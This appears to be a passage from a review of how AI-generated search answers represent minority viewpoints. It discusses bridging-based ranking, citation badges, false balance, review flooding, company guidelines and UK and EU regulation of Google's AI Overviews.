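Suppose raters are split into two equal camps at positions +1 and −1, all raters are equally generous, and the average rating is 0.5. Suppose also that 4% of all raters belong to a smaller group, such as the followers of a small religion, and that this group is split evenly between the two camps.

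| Note | Ratings | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both camps like it | 0.9 from everyone | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| One camp likes it | 1 from one camp, 0 from the other | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Only the small group likes it | 1 from the 4%, 0.1 from everyone else | 0.136 − 0.5 = −0.36 |

The small group's note does worse than a purely partisan one. This is reasonable if the note is wrong, but it also happens when the note corrects a false belief about the group that both camps share. The algorithm models one main line of disagreement, and the small group disagrees with everyone along it.

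Ranking statements by agreement across camps protects a 45% minority from a 55% majority and makes mass voting by one camp less effective. But an AI answer that kept only statements with cross-camp support would leave out most views that are rare in both camps. This ranking is better suited to finding the common ground in an answer than to deciding what else the answer should mention.

### Changes to what readers see

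Aral and colleagues propose that AI answers link every substantive claim to the passage that supports it, and use a badge to mark claims as contested when reputable sources disagree. They also propose that platforms set quotas so that answers draw on more than the usual few sites. On public-interest subjects such as health, they would require platforms to show a minimum number of varied links prominently.

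Links to exact passages would help small sites get credit, though the browsing data suggest that few people would click them. Citations can also mislead readers. In a large experiment that Aral and colleagues describe, people trusted AI search results more when they included references, even wrong or invented ones.

Contested-claim badges seem the most promising for minority views, because they show readers that another side exists even if the text leaves it out. But much depends on which sources count as "reputable". A badge based only on reputable sources would not appear when a few forums disagree with every large outlet. The quotas have the same weakness as any count of sources, because ten obscure sites can repeat one view.

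Nobody appears to have tested whether any of this keeps minority views in front of readers. Aral and colleagues cite experiments by Spatharioti and colleagues as evidence that such signals reduce over-reliance on AI without slowing people down, but those experiments dealt with mistakes in AI answers, not missing viewpoints. Aral and colleagues call for randomised trials of the badges and citations but report none. Researchers could easily run a trial by showing readers the same answer with and without a badge, then asking which other views exist and how many people hold them. The quarterly statistics that Aral and colleagues want platforms to publish would cover links, clicks and errors but not omitted views.

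### False balance and room for misinformation

The most familiar objection to all these remedies is that they can create false balance by presenting a settled question as evenly disputed. In a well-known case from journalism, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural causes explained it, although scientists were nowhere near evenly divided.

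Agrawal and colleagues distinguish questions of fact from questions of opinion. More evidence should narrow the range of answers to a question of fact, but on a question of opinion it should show the range of views more accurately. Protections for minority views apply to questions of opinion.

Most contested questions mix facts and value judgments, so the system has to separate them. An answer can be firm about how many deaths nuclear power has caused per unit of electricity and still leave open whether the remaining risk is worth taking. A system that separates them wrongly will either create doubt about settled facts or hide disagreement about values. The distinction also doesn't cover factual questions that are still open, where a minority of researchers may turn out to be right.

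Describing each view in proportion to its support solves much of the remaining problem. An answer can state that nearly all specialists accept a finding, that a few reject it, and why. The newspapers' mistake was to give the two sides equal space. Leaving out the minority view would be the opposite mistake, and readers who later came across that view would not know that anyone had examined it.

Including more views lets in more falsehoods. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that a method that faithfully represents minority opinions will also represent harmful ones. They recommend a safety filter that removes harmful opinions from both the candidates and the target, so that the system doesn't search for replacements. Somebody has to run the filter, and its errors will mostly affect unusual views. Reserving places is riskier for facts than for opinions. A system that reserved a place for any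 dissenting claim about a boxing match could have given it to the satirical post that misled an AI Overview about the winner.

Using more varied sources can also make answers more accurate. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked small models about invented events, so the answers could come only from the documents supplied. Adding documents of different kinds, such as news reports and blog posts, raised the share of correct answers by 17% to 47%, while adding copies or paraphrases of one document made no significant difference. All of the documents supported the right answer, so the experiment doesn't show how a document supporting a wrong answer would affect the results. It does suggest that replacing a repeated copy of the majority's page with something else would do little harm to accuracy.

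### Flooding, length and the list of viewpoints

Any system that gives views space in proportion to how often they appear gives people a reason to make them appear more often. If 50 of a product's 1,000 reviews make the same complaint, a proportional system with 20 places gives that complaint one. If a competitor then posts another 150 reviews with the same complaint, it makes up 200 of 1,150, or 17%, and gets three or four places. Language models can now write those reviews in 150 different styles, and the duplicate filter that Metales and colleagues tested missed every article that a model had reworded.

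A guaranteed single place for each view is harder to inflate, since a thousand copies still get only one place, but attackers would invent ten slightly different views to get ten places. Counting independent authors or owners instead of pages makes both tactics harder, but this is difficult on anonymous forums, where many minority views appear. Thakur and colleagues' method can also take its target from an outside source such as a survey, which no amount of posting would change. However, surveys exist for only a small share of the questions people ask, and few are large enough to measure a group of 2%.

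Including minority views also makes answers longer. At 20 words each, six views add 120 words, about the length of a statement from the Habermas Machine. Many readers will stop before the end, and those who wanted a quick answer will be annoyed. A single sentence that names the other positions and links to each would take perhaps 30 words. It would leave out the reasons, which are often what makes an unusual view worth knowing, but readers could search for a position by name.

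The hardest objection is that somebody has to decide what counts as a viewpoint. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* notes that the list researchers check an answer against depends on who proposed the views, who judged them defensible, and how the judges settled their disagreements. Two of Chen and Choi's three question sets allow exactly two viewpoints per question, one for and one against, and GPT-4 wrote most of them. A system could score perfectly on those sets while ignoring everyone who thinks the question is badly framed.

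The survey suggests keeping separate lists of recognised positions for different groups of people, so that a view that is marginal in the United States but common in Korea appears on the Korean list. This requires deciding which groups get a list, which can't be done neutrally. But a platform could be open about its decisions by publishing the positions it recognises on each major contested question, so that people it had left out could see the omission and complain.

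### Company policies and publisher controls

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published guidelines for their models both reject false balance. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should describe significant views fairly, particularly those with support from reliable sources, and give explanations in proportion to the weight of the evidence. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for balanced information on genuinely contested questions and plain statements where the evidence is clear. Neither document sets a threshold for how common a view must be to get a mention. "Significant" could mean 20% of people or 2%, and a model that leaves out the views of every small minority could still satisfy either document.

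In June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced a switch that lets a site keep its content out of AI Overviews and AI Mode without affecting its place in ordinary results. Google also said it had recently added Preferred Sources, which lets people choose sites they want to see more prominently, to both products. Preferred Sources helps niche sites that already have loyal readers, but not sites that readers have never heard of. It could also make AI answers echo people's existing views more if they choose only outlets they agree with.

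Google's switch for opting out of AI Overviews went first to some site owners in the UK. According to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*, it was still available to only some owners in August, and sites are included unless they opt out. *Search generative AI controls rolling out beyond the UK*, a blog post by the marketing agency Herdl, reports that owners in the United States and elsewhere had begun to see it. The switch gives small publishers some bargaining power, but if the only site that explains a minority view opts out, that view may disappear from AI answers.

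The switch was partly a response to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which imposed a set of duties on Google on 3 June 2026. Under CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give publishers effective controls over the use of their content in generative AI, explain how it uses that content, supply figures on how people engage with it, take reasonable steps to attribute it clearly and accurately, and publish its approach to attribution. CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* counts everyone who makes content available on the web as a publisher, so a hobby forum has the same rights as a newspaper. Publishers can also refuse to let Google use their content to fine-tune its models, according to SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act*. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*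 reports that Google has nine months to comply, until about March 2027.

A second requirement followed on 17 June. Google must rank organic results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and the CMA applies this to AI Overviews as well. Google must also warn businesses of significant changes and deal with their complaints. The deadline is six months later, in mid-December 2026. A ranking that rewards popularity could probably still count as objective and non-discriminatory, as long as it rewards everyone's popularity in the same way.

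The regulator has not yet decided on a third measure, about users' choice of search service. It consulted on updated proposals in September and published the responses on 26 October (CMA, *Google's general search services*, 2026). Wraight (2026) reported on 5 November, in *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule*, that the regulator was still analysing them. If such a rule led more people to use different search services, it could increase the variety of answers seen across the population, even if each service's answers stayed as narrow as before.

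European Union law is more relevant because it explicitly mentions pluralism. Under the Digital Services Act, very large search engines, including Google Search, must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to media freedom and pluralism. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, requires member states to examine how media mergers affect pluralism. From May 2027, it will also give people the right to change the default settings that determine which media their devices and interfaces offer. These rules protect a range of outlets and owners, but none of them requires an individual answer to include more than one view.

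The European Commission also opened an antitrust investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2025, partly because publishers had no way to keep their content out of them, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), a Chinese trade report. The report suggests that Google's new switch may help the company address that concern. A settlement on those terms would give publishers more control over whether AI answers use their work, but Google would still decide which of the remaining views an answer includes.
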